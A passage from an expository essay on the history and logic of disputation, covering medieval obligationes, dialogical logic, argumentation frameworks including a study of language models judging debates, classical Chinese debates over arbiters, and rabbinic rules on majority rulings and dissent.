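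If a master would have given the same ruling whatever the arguments were, the ruling is no evidence that he was right. Listeners could still learn something from his replies, as long as he faced the best objections. But the rule gave him a reason to avoid them, and a duty to answer every objection does little good if the master can keep the hardest ones from being raised. Luis Coronel, who wrote about the statute in the early sixteenth century, asked what a loyal teacher should do if he found an argument against the Church's position and couldn't refute it. Coronel answered that the teacher shouldn't mention it to his students.

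The limits left some room. In the fourteenth century, colleagues criticised the arts master John Buridan for bringing theology into a discussion of whether a vacuum is possible. He replied that he had sworn to decide such questions in favour of the faith, so he had to say what theology taught or break his oath. The oath had lapsed by the time of Coronel, who couldn't remember anyone taking it.

### Had disputation decayed into wrangling?

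People complained about disputation even while it flourished. Novikoff quotes a thirteenth-century chancellor of the University of Paris who compared its professors to fighting cocks. The encyclopaedist Vincent of Beauvais thought that hardly one debater in many thousands was modest, and that the rest obscured the truth by struggling with each other. In 1317 Pope John XXII objected to useless questions.

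Renaissance humanists, who wanted to revive classical learning, criticized disputation more harshly. Juan Luis Vives, who had studied at Paris, complained in 1531 that students learned never to fall silent, in case they seemed to have given in, and that they disputed at meals, in the baths and even in church. If he was right, they were learning to treat an unanswered objection as a disgrace rather than a reason to think again. In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke dismissed disputation as "learned gibberish".

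Novikoff replies that Locke owed more to his scholastic education at Oxford than he admitted, since the critics of the old curriculum had learned how to argue by studying it. He also shows that disputation spread far beyond the universities, into poetry, public debates and music. In some thirteenth-century motets by Philip the Chancellor, one voice attacks the clergy while another praises them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks disputation was a sterile academic habit, but it doesn't answer Vives, because a custom can spread widely without helping people find the truth. Novikoff's own examples include the public disputations between Christians and Jews at Paris in 1240 and Barcelona in 1263. These used the university's form of argument, but they didn't address an open question, since Christians staged them to show that their religion was true. The review *Novikoff, The Medieval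 Culture of Disputation* (2014) also points out that he never quite defines disputation, which makes its influence easier to find.

Vives's complaint fits some kinds of disputation better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later forms that taught students techniques for beating an opponent. In one of these, the *obligatio*, the respondent could defend a statement that everyone present knew to be false.

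## What happens when debate becomes a formal game?

In an *obligatio*, the opponent, who acted as challenger, began with a statement that was usually false, such as "You are in Rome" when the respondent was a student in Oxford. If the respondent accepted this claim, he had to defend it until the game ended, though neither player was trying to find out whether it was true. The opponent then proposed other statements one at a time, and the respondent conceded, denied or doubted each of them. When the opponent called "Time's up", they could check the answers for mistakes.

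Logicians wrote rulebooks for these games from the early thirteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* treats the rules that Walter Burley wrote at Oxford in about 1302 as the standard ones. They come to this:

1. Concede the starting claim whenever the opponent proposes it.
2. Concede whatever follows from the starting claim and your earlier answers.
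3. Deny whatever conflicts with them.
4. If a statement neither follows nor conflicts, it is *irrelevant*, and you answer truthfully. Concede it if it is true, deny it if it is false, and say that you doubt it if you don't know.

All the answers also refer to the same moment. In an example from *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles* (Read, 2013), a respondent who concedes that he is sitting and then stands up must go on conceding that he is sitting.

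In *obligationes*, the opponent tried to make the respondent grant something impossible that the starting claim didn't force him to grant. According to Uckelman (2012), in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages*, the thirteenth-century logician Nicholas of Paris thought these games were dialectical in how they worked but sophistical in their aim, which was to trap the respondent.

### How to prove that a student is a bishop

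Suppose that the respondent is neither in Rome nor a bishop. Burley's rules let the opponent make him one in three steps:

1. **"You are in Rome."** This is the starting claim. The respondent accepts it, because it could be true.
2. **"You are not in Rome or you are a bishop."** The starting claim doesn't settle this, since there are bishops in Rome and also people who aren't bishops. The statement is therefore irrelevant, and he answers truthfully. He isn't in Rome, so it is true, and he concedes it.
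3. **"You are a bishop."** He has accepted that he is in Rome, and conceded that he is either not in Rome or a bishop. It follows that he is a bishop, so he must concede that too.

The trick works with any false starting claim *p* and any statement *q* that is compatible with it. "Not-*p* or *q*" is true because *p* is false, and together with *p* it entails *q*. Burley listed this as a useful rule. He didn't mind the result because the game was about how statements are related, so a respondent who ends up granting that he is a bishop has answered correctly.

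The order of the statements matters, though. If the opponent had proposed "You are a bishop" first, it would have been irrelevant and false, and the respondent would have denied it. He would then have had to deny the true statement "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" because it conflicts with his other answers.

Some logicians disliked this. Roger Swyneshed, who wrote his rules between 1330 and 1335, tested relevance against the starting claim alone and ignored earlier answers. "You are a bishop" doesn't follow from "You are in Rome", so it stays irrelevant and the respondent can truthfully deny it. Richard Kilvington had suggested another change in the 1320s, which was to answer as if the starting claim were true. Being in Rome wouldn't make the student a bishop, so by Kilvington's reasoning he should deny the second statement as well:

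| Statement | Burley | Swyneshed | Kilvington |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are in Rome. | concede | concede | concede |
| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop. | concede | concede | deny |
| You are a bishop. | concede | deny | deny |

Swyneshed's answers can't all be right, because if the student is in Rome, and is either not in Rome or a bishop, then he is a bishop. Swyneshed openly accepted this, and said that a respondent may have to concede an "or" statement and deny both its halves. Most surviving rulebooks reject his approach, and Paul of Venice punned on his name by referring to the "swinish" opinion.

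Read thinks Swyneshed's logic is perfectly orthodox, because conceding a statement in the game is different from calling it true. Mikko Yrjönsuuri, a historian of logic, compared the method to bookkeeping with two accounts, one for whatever the starting claim settles and the other for the facts. "You are in Rome" belongs in the first account and the other two answers in the second. Each account is consistent, and a contradiction appears only when somebody combines them. This is a reasonable defence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Swyneshed never separates the accounts himself.

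Kilvington's answers are consistent and don't require a student to concede that he is a bishop. But to give them, the respondent must work out what would be true if he were in Rome, which he can't do by logic alone. Two honest players could disagree, and they couldn't use the rules to determine who was right.

### What was the game for?

No record of an actual *obligatio* survives, so historians have to infer its purpose from the rulebooks and from other texts that borrow its vocabulary. Read thinks it was an exercise in logic. He quotes an anonymous author from the 1330s who writes that a respondent, like a liar, needs a good memory, and that the art trains him to notice what he has granted so that he doesn't grant two incompatible things.

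Other scholars have looked for a theory behind the exercise. Paul Spade thought the game was a way of reasoning about counterfactuals, or what would be the case if something false were true. This explains why players answered irrelevant statements truthfully, since people who imagine being in Rome normally leave everything else as it is. But an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives a strong objection. Burley's respondent can end up conceding anything compatible with the starting claim, so a student who starts from the claim that he is in Rome might have to concede that he is a bishop, though nobody thinks being in Rome would make him one.

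Uckelman adds that a person can reason alone about counterfactuals, so this reading doesn't explain why the game needs two players. This objection is weaker, because being questioned by someone else also helps people learn to reason alone. She makes the same objection to Yrjönsuuri's related reading that *obligationes* were thought experiments.

Henrik Lagerlund and Erik Olsson read Burley's rules as a theory of belief revision, or how people should change their beliefs when they learn something new. A person who learns that he is in Rome should drop the beliefs that conflict with this and keep the rest. The bishop example is a problem here too. The student believes "I am not in Rome or I am a bishop" only because he believes that he isn't in Rome. If he learned that he was in Rome, he would drop both beliefs, but Burley's rules make him keep the "or" statement.

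*Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (Dutilh Novaes, 2005) describes a contest in which the respondent loses if he concedes statements that cannot all be true, and the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent until time runs out. Under Burley's rules, a careful respondent can always win. He starts from a claim that could be true. He can then concede any statement that follows from his earlier answers, deny any that conflicts with them, and answer either way if it does neither. Each of these answers keeps him consistent, however many statements the opponent puts forward.

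This reading fits Burley much better than Swyneshed, whose respondent can follow every rule and still give inconsistent answers. Dutilh Novaes (2006) tested the reading on Swyneshed's theory and asked whether his version was instead a game of recognising inferences. Even under Burley's rules, consistency isn't quite enough. Uckelman observes that a respondent could stay consistent by doubting everything after the starting claim, but he would break the rule about answering irrelevant statements truthfully.

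The training and game readings fit together well, because a game that a careful player can always win is good practice in being careful. But since a careful respondent can defend any starting claim that could be true, whether or not it is, a successful defence is no evidence for the claim. In the elenchus, a refutation could at least embarrass someone who believed the thesis.

### Logic as a contest

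Players of an *obligatio* had to know already what follows from what. In *dialogical logic*, the game itself determines this. Krabbe, in *Lorenzen dialogue games*, traces it to 1958, when the German logician Paul Lorenzen defined some logical words by how people can challenge and defend statements that contain them. Lorenzen then developed the approach with Kuno Lorenz. The main rules are simple:

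| If a player says | The other player can | The first player must then |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | choose one half and ask for it | state that half |
| A or B | ask which | state either half |
| if A, then B | state A | state B |
| not A | state A | attack A, if possible, since there is no defence |

The defender may state a simple sentence only after the challenger has stated it, so nobody can win by knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives an example game in symbols. In words, it might begin with Ana defending "If the well is foul and the river is low, then the well is foul."

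1. Ben challenges her by stating the first part: "The well is foul and the river is low."
2. Ana asks him for the first half of what he said.
3. Ben has to say, "The well is foul."
4. Ana can now say, "The well is foul," which is what she needed. Ben has no move left, and she wins.

Ana has proved nothing about the well. Her statement is *valid*, meaning true whatever the facts are, but winning once doesn't prove even that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives two examples. "The well isn't foul, or if it is foul then it is foul" is valid, but a defender who chooses the first half loses. "The well is foul, and if it is foul then it is foul" isn't valid, but its defender wins if the challenger carelessly asks for the second half. A statement is valid only if its defender has a *winning strategy*, a way to win whatever the challenger does, and a judge who watches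 one debate sees only one of the possible games.

Small changes in the rules also change which statements are valid. Suppose Ana defends "The well is foul or it isn't." When Ben asks which, she can't say that it is foul because he hasn't said so, so she has to choose "It isn't." Ben attacks by saying, "The well is foul." Now that Ben has said this, Ana could switch to the first half, but Lorenzen's original rules let her answer a challenge only once, so she loses. If the rules let her answer again, she wins. The first set of rules gives *intuitionistic* logic, in which a person needs a proof of one half to assert "A or B", and the second gives ordinary logic. Gautama and Taşköprüzade disagreed about a similar question, whether a debater may change his reason.

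Dutilh Novaes has argued that the original games are purely adversarial, but Wilfrid Hodges had earlier argued that some attacks help the other player, as when Ben gives Ana the sentence she needs.

### Keeping a record

Hamblin's dialogue system of 1970 was meant for arguments in general. Uckelman (2012), in *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems*, notes that *obligationes* were among his inspirations. Each debater has a *commitment store*, a public list of the statements he or she has to answer for. In one of Hamblin's systems, five kinds of move affect the stores roughly as follows:

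| Move | Effect on the stores |
|---|---|
| "S." | adds S to the speaker's store, and to the hearer's unless the hearer objects at once |
| "I'm not committed to S." | removes S from the speaker's store |
| "Is it S or T?" | adds "S or T" to the speaker's store, and to the hearer's unless the hearer objects at once |
| "Why S?" | adds S to the hearer's store unless the hearer denies or disowns it |
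| "Resolve S." | changes nothing yet, but the hearer, who is committed to both S and not-S, must now withdraw one |

The third row shows how a question can contain an assumption. If Ben asks whether the fever came from the well or the river, and Ana starts to answer, she is recorded as agreeing that it came from one of them. The record makes the assumption visible, and she can withdraw it later. However, silence counts as agreement, which favours whoever thinks faster.

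In an *obligatio*, only the respondent has such a record. Uckelman points out that the opponent makes all the statements but is committed to none of them, while the respondent becomes committed only by conceding or denying them.

### Rules for different conversations

A move that is fair in one kind of conversation can be a trick in another. In 1995 Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six main types of dialogue, which the villagers can illustrate:

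| Type | Main aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | resolve a conflict of views | Ana and Ben argue about whether the well caused the fever. |
| Inquiry | establish what is true | The council collects evidence about who fell ill. |
| Information-seeking | pass on what somebody knows | Ana asks the miller how his family treats its water. |
| Deliberation | decide what to do | The council discusses whether to close the well. |
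| Negotiation | make a deal | Two families bargain over who will pay for a new well. |
| Eristic | bring a conflict into the open | Ana and Ben trade insults. |

People often shift from one type of dialogue to another, and this can help. Ana and Ben could pause their argument to ask the miller about his water. A shift is illicit when one party makes it without the other's agreement or hides it. For example, Ben might say he'll vote against repairing Ana's roof unless she stops blaming the well. Threats are normal in a negotiation, but this one gives Ana no reason to think the well is safe. A hidden shift can be harder to catch. If the council thinks Ben is helping with an inquiry while he is only trying to persuade it, nobody will ask what he has left out.

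Uckelman says *obligationes* don't fit any of the six types, because both players know whether the starting claim is true and neither is trying to persuade the other. She proposes a new type, for checking whether someone can hold a set of statements consistently. An anonymous reviewer suggested to her that the game might test the respondent's skill, which fits Read's view that it trained students.

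*Pragma-dialectics*, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, concentrates on persuasion. It has ten rules for resolving a disagreement reasonably, and it counts a fallacy as a violation of one of them. These are two of the rules, in paraphrase:

- **Burden of proof.** A party who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if the other party asks.
- **Closure.** If a party fails to defend a standpoint, that party must withdraw it. If the defence succeeds, the other party must withdraw their doubts.

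Alfred broke the first rule when he asked Dana to prove that Bob hadn't stolen the rake. The Paris students who Vives said would never fall silent were breaking the second. Other rules forbid attacking a standpoint that nobody has put forward, defending one with irrelevant arguments, and falsely claiming that the other side has assumed something.

Critics object that these rules aim at conclusions both parties can rationally accept, and such conclusions may be false. If Ana and Ben both believed that fevers come from the moon, they could follow all ten rules and still agree on a wrong answer. In *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, Keating thinks Nyāya philosophers can help, because they required debaters in a vāda to support their theses with sources of knowledge such as perception. This requirement directs the debate toward truth, but the debaters still have to judge whether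 someone saw what he says he saw.

### What a scorekeeper can check

Someone who knows nothing about fevers could still have caught Ben's mistake. His conclusion relied on the unstated assumption that a cause of illness sickens everyone exposed to it. A scorekeeper would make him ask Ana openly to accept this assumption, and she might refuse.

But if she granted it, the same scorekeeper would have to declare Ben the winner. The boiled water would never come up, because it neither follows from anything Ana has said nor conflicts with it. That makes it irrelevant in Burley's sense, even though it is the most important fact in the case. The rules don't require Ben to mention it, and the scorekeeper can't use them to discover that he is hiding it or that the assumption is false. The scorekeeper can only check how the statements are related, so someone else has to find out which are true and what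 is missing.

Researchers in computational argumentation have tried to measure more than contradiction. They draw a debate as a network in which arguments attack or support one another, and use formulas called *argumentation semantics* to score each argument. In a formula named QuAD, for instance, an argument with one attacker and no supporters gets the score

*w* × (1 − *s*),

where *w* is its starting weight and *s* is the attacker's score. Suppose that every argument starts at 0.5. Ben's point about the healthy family attacks Ana's thesis and lowers it to 0.25. If somebody then mentions the boiled water, this attacks Ben's point and lowers it to 0.25, so Ana's thesis rises to 0.375. The formula correctly gives less weight to an objection that somebody has answered. But the scores would be the same if the family had never boiled their water and somebody had made it up.

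Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether language models rank arguments as QuAD does. They used 19 short debates from an online encyclopedia of arguments for and against various proposals, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models saw the arguments in order but not which ones attacked or supported which, and had to rank them from strongest to weakest. In one condition they got only instructions. In another, they also saw three other debates with a step-by-step analysis of each. The scores below are average rank correlations for four models, where 1 means the same order as QuAD and 0 means no relationship:

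| Debate | Number of arguments | Instructions only | With three worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online debates | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Play, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Play, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Play, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The examples helped the models, and longer debates were harder for them. With examples, the models also got better at identifying which arguments attacked or supported others. On the online debates, a combined measure of how many of these links they found and how many of those were correct rose from 0.31 with step-by-step reasoning and no examples to 0.71 with three examples.

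The order of the arguments mattered too. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled them for one model, Llama 3 70B, without changing how they were related. With worked examples, the model's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. It had apparently relied on the flow of conversation to guess which argument answered which. People might also find a shuffled debate hard to follow, so this may not be a weakness specific to language models.

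The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. It is also unclear how closely a judge should agree with QuAD, because the study gave every argument the same starting weight, whether true or false. A model could therefore lose marks for recognising a false argument and ranking it last.

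## What if no judge can settle the dispute?

When the rules of a debate can't show who is right, somebody has to decide, as the master did at Paris. Chinese philosophers of the fourth and third centuries BCE disagreed about whether anybody could. The later Mohists held that in every proper dispute, the side whose claim fits the facts wins. A writer in the *Zhuangzi* doubted that any judge could settle a dispute, and Xunzi wanted rulers to fix the meanings of words. Some centuries later, the rabbis put disputes to a vote and recorded the losing opinions.

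### Ox or non-ox

The Mohists followed Mozi, who taught that people should care about everyone impartially. Later Mohists wrote a collection of very short statements with explanations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons* dates to between the late fourth and mid-third centuries BCE. Their word for disputation, *biàn*, also means drawing distinctions. *Distinctions, judgment, and reasoning in classical Chinese thought* (Fraser, 2012) explains that in the strict sense it means a dispute over whether a word applies to a thing.

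In the Mohists' example, one person calls an animal an ox and the other calls it a non-ox. The two claims can't both be right, or, in the translation in the Chinese Text Project's *Exposition of Canon I*, "necessarily one of them does not fit". They can't both be wrong either, because everything is one or the other. The side whose claim fits the animal wins. Other disagreements don't count as disputation:

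| What the two sides call the animal | Can both be right? | Can both be wrong? | Is it disputation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "whelp" and "dog" | yes | yes | no |
| "ox" and "horse" | no | yes | no |
| "ox" and "non-ox" | no | no | yes |

Winning in this sense doesn't require a judge. If Ana says a distant animal is an ox and Ben says it isn't, Ana wins if it is an ox, even if the whole council sides with Ben. Fraser argues in *Truth in Pre-Han Thought* that the Mohists use "fit" here much as English speakers use "true".

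The Mohists also discuss the claim that disputation has no winner. They answer that this doesn't fit, because two people whom the facts leave without a winner weren't engaged in disputation in the first place. Their definition also makes the claim defeat itself:

1. A sceptic says that no disputation has a winner, and a Mohist says that some do.
2. These claims contradict each other, so the two of them are engaged in disputation.
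3. If the sceptic's claim fits, he wins.
4. But then a disputation has a winner, so his claim doesn't fit after all.

The Mohists don't spell out these steps, but they argue similarly elsewhere. According to *Chinese Logic*, they held that nobody can consistently "reject rejection", because doing so requires making an exception for one's own rejection.

This shows that a proper dispute has a right answer, but not that anyone can find it. The Mohists also knew that some disputes aren't proper ones. If two people argue about whether a herd of oxen and horses is oxen, one can point to the oxen and the other to the horses, and neither can win. Ana and Ben's dispute about the well was similar, since each could point to part of the truth.

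### Are robbers people?

The Mohists compared the thing in dispute with a model to find out which claim fit. Debaters can check whether a shape is a circle by comparing it with another circle or using a pair of compasses. Oxen are harder to identify because the debaters have to know which similarities matter. Teeth and tails don't distinguish oxen from horses, since both animals have them, and horns don't either, since some oxen have none.

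The Mohists' own arguments show how hard this can be. They wanted people to care about everyone, but they apparently also approved of killing robbers. Critics seem to have objected that robbers are people, so killing robbers is killing people. The Mohists replied with comparisons. Carts are wood, but riding a cart isn't "riding wood". Robbers are people, but wishing there were no robbers isn't wishing there were no people. They concluded that killing robbers likewise isn't killing people.

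The critics could answer with another comparison. The Mohists accepted that white horses are horses and that riding a white horse is riding a horse. One side must be right about the robbers, but each has a comparison in its favour. The critics' comparison seems better, because a wish for no robbers could come true if all the robbers reformed, whereas killing a robber always leaves a dead person.

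The Mohists warned that such comparisons hold only up to a point, and said that debaters should ask of others only what they ask of themselves. These are good rules, but here the Mohists seem to have chosen the comparison that saved their doctrine, and nobody else had the authority to correct them.

### An arbiter has to agree with somebody

The *Zhuangzi* is a collection of writings by several authors, named after a philosopher of the fourth century BCE. In its second chapter, a speaker imagines that you and he have argued and that you have won. He asks whether this makes you right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

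1. Beating somebody in an argument doesn't show that the winner is right.
2. So you and I need an arbiter.
3. Any arbiter agrees with you, with me, with both of us or with neither.
4. If he agrees with you, he can't settle the matter, because he already shares your view. The same goes if he agrees with me.
5. If he agrees with neither of us, he has only added a third opinion. If he agrees with both, he hasn't chosen.
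6. So no arbiter can settle it.

The speaker ends by asking whether we should wait for yet another person. But the next arbiter would also have to agree with somebody, so we would need another arbiter to judge him, and so on without end.

A Mohist could correctly reply that the animal is still either an ox or a non-ox, but the speaker is asking how anyone could know which. By "winner", the Mohists mean the person whose claim fits the facts, while the speaker means only someone who has beaten an opponent. The Mohists and the speaker can both be right, since a dispute may have a winner in the Mohist sense whom nobody can identify.

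The fourth step is the weakest. An arbiter who agrees with you after hearing the arguments needn't have agreed with you before, and you and I may have some other reason to trust him. Suppose he has been right in 80% of similar cases where people later learned the answer. If your view and mine seemed equally likely at first, the view he chooses now has an 80% chance of being right. We could also accept him before we know how he will rule, as Varadarāja required debaters in India to do. A majority of three such judges would be right about 90% of the time, but only if the judges didn't tend to make the same mistakes. The same condition applies to panels of AI judges.

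The argument is much stronger when the parties disagree about what would count as being right. A Buddhist and a worshipper of Viṣṇu, for example, have no agreed way to check whether a judge's past rulings on Viṣṇu's existence were correct.

The same chapter also challenges the Mohists more directly. Its author writes that things "are made so by calling them so", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Names*. For example, a farmer may group draft horses with oxen, because both pull things, and put racehorses in a separate group. The Mohists probably thought that animals belong to natural kinds however farmers group them. But a Mohist could give up that view and keep most of his theory, because once two farmers agree that they want an animal to pull a plough, they can harness one and see whether it can.

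The author thinks people can live well by adapting to each situation as it comes, without settling such disputes or looking harder for a judge. His advice is good for a question like whether a white horse is a horse, but it helps less when people have to act on the answer, as when a village with a fever must decide whether to close the well.

### Can a ruler fix the meanings of words?

Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, rejected this. He thought that disorder followed when people used words as they liked, and he blamed the *disputers*, clever arguers who often advised rulers. He singled out Hui Shi, whom he paired with Deng Xi, a lawyer who had lived about 200 years earlier. According to Xunzi, they claimed, among other things, that mountains and abysses are level.

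Deng Xi was famous for treating both sides of a case as acceptable. According to *The Annals of Lü Buwei*, a rich man drowned, and the person who found the body asked the man's family for too much money to return it. Deng Xi told the family not to worry, because nobody else would buy it. When the finder became anxious and consulted him, Deng Xi told him not to worry either, because the family couldn't buy it anywhere else. Both pieces of advice were sensible, but following them left the body unburied.

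Xunzi also mentions the claim that a white horse is not a horse, which Gongsun Long had made notorious. One of the arguments for it is that a brown horse will do for somebody who wants a horse, but not for somebody who wants a white horse, so a white horse and a horse must be different things. This shows that "white horse" and "horse" have different meanings, but it doesn't follow that white horses aren't horses. Xunzi's solution was that some names are more general than others, so both names can apply to the same animal.

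But Xunzi apparently saw disputation as a poor substitute for a wise ruler who would fix the names. In a passage that Fraser translates, he says that the sage-kings are gone and that the gentleman has no power to oversee bad statements or punishments to forbid them, so he turns to disputation. If people don't understand a thing, the gentleman names it. If that fails, he tries to agree with them on what the name refers to, then explains, and only then disputes.

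A ruler can end some disputes this way. If he decrees that "foul" means "brown", Ana and Ben can stop arguing about whether the well is foul. But the decree doesn't affect who falls ill. It could make the illness harder to explain, because nobody could call clear water foul. And if the ruler himself uses names badly, the gentleman still has no judge who can settle the dispute.

Another third-century BCE text, attributed to Zou Yan, offers a more trusting view of debaters. Good debaters make clear what they are talking about and share what they know, so that "the winner doesn't lose what he defends, and the loser gains what he's seeking". Bad ones twist each other's words and compete to be the last to stop.

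### "It is not in heaven"

The rabbis needed rulings because their disputes were often about what Jewish law required people to do. Their usual rule was to follow the majority. The most famous story about this rule, in the tractate Bava Metzia of the Babylonian Talmud, concerns an oven that had been cut into sections and reassembled with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer held that such an oven couldn't become ritually impure, but the other rabbis held that it could.

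Rabbi Eliezer gave every argument he could, and the other rabbis accepted none of them. He said that if he was right, a carob tree would prove it, and the tree moved a hundred cubits. They answered that a carob tree proves nothing. A stream then flowed backwards, and the walls of the study house began to lean, but they still disagreed. Finally a voice from heaven announced that the law always agreed with Rabbi Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua replied by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi later explained that God had already given the law, which requires people to follow the majority. When somebody asked the prophet Elijah how God had reacted, Elijah said that God had laughed and admitted that his children had defeated him.

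Here the arbiter agreed with one side, and the rabbis on the other side refused to accept him. They argued that he had left the decision to them, though they couldn't object that he might be mistaken.

A verdict can settle what people should do or what is true. A vote is good at settling what people should do, because everybody can count the hands and then follow the same rule about ovens. It is also some evidence about what is true, but Rabbi Eliezer may have been right despite losing the vote. Some readers think the vote itself made the oven liable to impurity, just as a vote in parliament can make something illegal. This is plausible for ritual purity, but a vote can't change whether a well is safe.

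The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, applies the distinction to a scholar who disagrees with the high court. He may go home and teach that the court was wrong, but if he tells people to act on his view, he commits a capital offence.

At the end of the oven story, the majority burned everything Rabbi Eliezer had declared pure, then excommunicated him, and he wept. The Talmud's editors placed the story in a discussion of hurting people with words, so they probably didn't mean it only as praise for the majority.

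### For the sake of heaven

According to the Mishnah, as translated in Sefaria's *English Explanation of Pirkei Avot*, "Every dispute that is for the sake of Heaven, will in the end endure". Its example is the dispute between Hillel and Shammai, two teachers who lived around the beginning of the first century CE. Its example of a dispute that won't endure is Korah's rebellion against Moses in the Bible. In a commentary included in Dafyomi.co.il's *Pirkei Avot*, the fifteenth-century rabbi Bartenura attributes the difference to motive, since Hillel and Shammai wanted the truth while Korah wanted power.

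This test has the same weakness as other tests of motive. In the book of Numbers, Korah says that the whole community is holy and asks why Moses and his brother set themselves above it. An honest reformer could have said the same, so Korah's words don't reveal his motive. Whether a dispute endures is easier to observe than motive, but only long afterwards.

The Talmud tells of a dispute decided partly by how one side treated the other's views, which a listener can check sooner. For three years, the schools of Hillel and Shammai each insisted that the law agreed with them. According to the tractate Eruvin, a voice from heaven then declared that the words of both were "the words of the living God", but that the law followed the school of Hillel. The Talmud explains that Hillel's followers were kind and humble, and that they taught Shammai's views as well as their own, even stating Shammai's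 first.

These habits don't prove that Hillel's school was right about any particular law. But people who can state the other side's case have at least heard the objections. The reason also gives later debaters who hope to win an incentive to describe their rivals fairly.

The rabbis accepted this heavenly voice, although they had rejected the one in the oven story. Medieval commentators explained that Hillel's school was already the majority, and that the only doubt was whether the majority should prevail when Shammai's followers were sharper.

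Interpreters disagree about how far the rabbis believed in more than one truth. A modern writer quoted on Sefaria says, "In heaven there is truth; on earth there are truths." *Tosafot Yom Tov on Pirkei Avot*, a seventeenth-century commentary available on Sefaria, is much less pluralist. It says that disputes multiplied because the students of Hillel and Shammai hadn't fully absorbed what their teachers taught.

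Historians also disagree about whether early rabbis welcomed disagreement. Daniel Boyarin argued in 2004 that late editors of the Babylonian Talmud largely created this picture of them. Steven Fraade replied in 2007 that much earlier rabbinic texts already put conflicting interpretations side by side. But people can record two views without believing both, and Rabbi Eliezer's colleagues showed little tolerance for his view.

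### Why write down the losing view?

If the law follows the majority, it isn't obvious why anyone should record what the minority thought. The Mishnah's tractate Eduyot gives two reasons, which point in opposite directions:

- A later court may prefer the minority's view, and can then rely on it.
- If somebody later claims to have learned that view as a tradition, others can tell him that he learned the side that lost.

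The first reason keeps the question open, and the second stops people from reopening it by accident. A village council could use both. Suppose it votes to leave the well open, and the clerk records that Ana blamed the water and Ben mentioned that the miller's family was healthy. If the fever returns, the next council can start by asking what was different about the miller's family. If the clerk records only the result, the next council will have to start the discussion from the beginning.

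### When every judge agrees

A court of 23 judges heard capital cases. In the tractate Sanhedrin, Rav Kahana says that if all of them vote to convict, the defendant goes free. The court had to wait overnight before convicting, in case somebody thought of a defence, and judges who all think the defendant is guilty will no longer look for one.

Unanimity can also be a sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty and each of 23 judges, voting independently, is right 90% of the time. But in one trial in ten, a rumour makes every judge convict, whatever the evidence. When all 23 convict, the defendant is guilty only about 64% of the time. A vote of 20 to 3 to convict would leave almost no doubt of guilt, because the three dissents would show that the rumour had not decided the vote.

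When the evidence is clear, the rule would free many murderers. If each judge is right 99% of the time, unanimous convictions are correct about 89% of the time. A judge who understood the rule could also vote to acquit to ensure a conviction. Probably no court faced this problem, since Jewish courts had stopped passing death sentences long before Rav Kahana's time.

### Twenty-four objections

The rabbis valued a good challenger even when they didn't need a verdict. Bava Metzia tells of Rabbi Yoḥanan and his study partner Resh Lakish, a former bandit. They were arguing about when a sword counts as finished and can therefore become impure. Rabbi Yoḥanan said it is finished in the furnace, and Resh Lakish said it is finished when the smith cools it in water. "A robber knows his trade," said Rabbi Yoḥanan. The insult led to a bitter quarrel, and Resh Lakish fell ill and died.

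Rabbi Yoḥanan was so miserable that the other rabbis sent him a new partner, Elazar ben Pedat. Whatever Rabbi Yoḥanan said, Elazar told him of a teaching that supported it. Rabbi Yoḥanan complained that Elazar was not like Resh Lakish. Whenever Rabbi Yoḥanan said something, Resh Lakish would raise 24 objections, Rabbi Yoḥanan would give 24 answers, and they would both understand the law better. He told Elazar that he already knew he had good reasons for his views and didn't need somebody to tell him so.

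## Must debaters be sincere, or are good rules enough?

Resh Lakish may not have believed all 24 of his objections, and Rabbi Yoḥanan doesn't seem to have cared. Others have gone further and argued both sides of a question. Nobody can believe both, so at least one of their speeches defends a view they reject or doubt. If such speeches can still help people find the truth, debaters don't always have to be sincere.

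### Speaking on both sides

In the fifth century BCE, the sophist Protagoras reportedly said that every matter has two opposed arguments. He also claimed that he could make the weaker argument the stronger, a skill that Aristophanes mocked in the *Clouds*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020), both claims were probably part of his training in argument. But his book of opposing arguments is lost, and little evidence remains of how he taught.

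The *Dissoi Logoi* (roughly "double arguments"), an anonymous work from slightly later, gives a better idea of such speeches. *On the Unity of the Dissoi Logoi* (Wolfsdorf, 2020) dates it to the first decade or so after the Peloponnesian War, which ended in 404 BCE. The author first sides with people who say that good and bad are the same thing. Illness is bad for the sick but good for doctors, and broken pots are bad for everyone except potters. Then he argues, still speaking for himself, that good and bad are different, because otherwise anyone who had helped his parents would also have harmed them.

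Both speeches are partly right. The first shows that one event can be good for one person and bad for another, but this doesn't prove the claim the second speech argues against, that being good is the same as being bad. The author doesn't point this out there, but readers can work it out by comparing the speeches.

He sometimes argues better for one side than the other. In another pair of speeches, he says that if people piled up everything they found shameful, and everyone then took away what they found seemly, nothing would be left. When he switches sides, he replies that people who had brought horses to the pile would take away only horses. This misses the point, because two people can disagree about a horse without the horse changing. We can't tell whether he had no better reply or didn't look for one.

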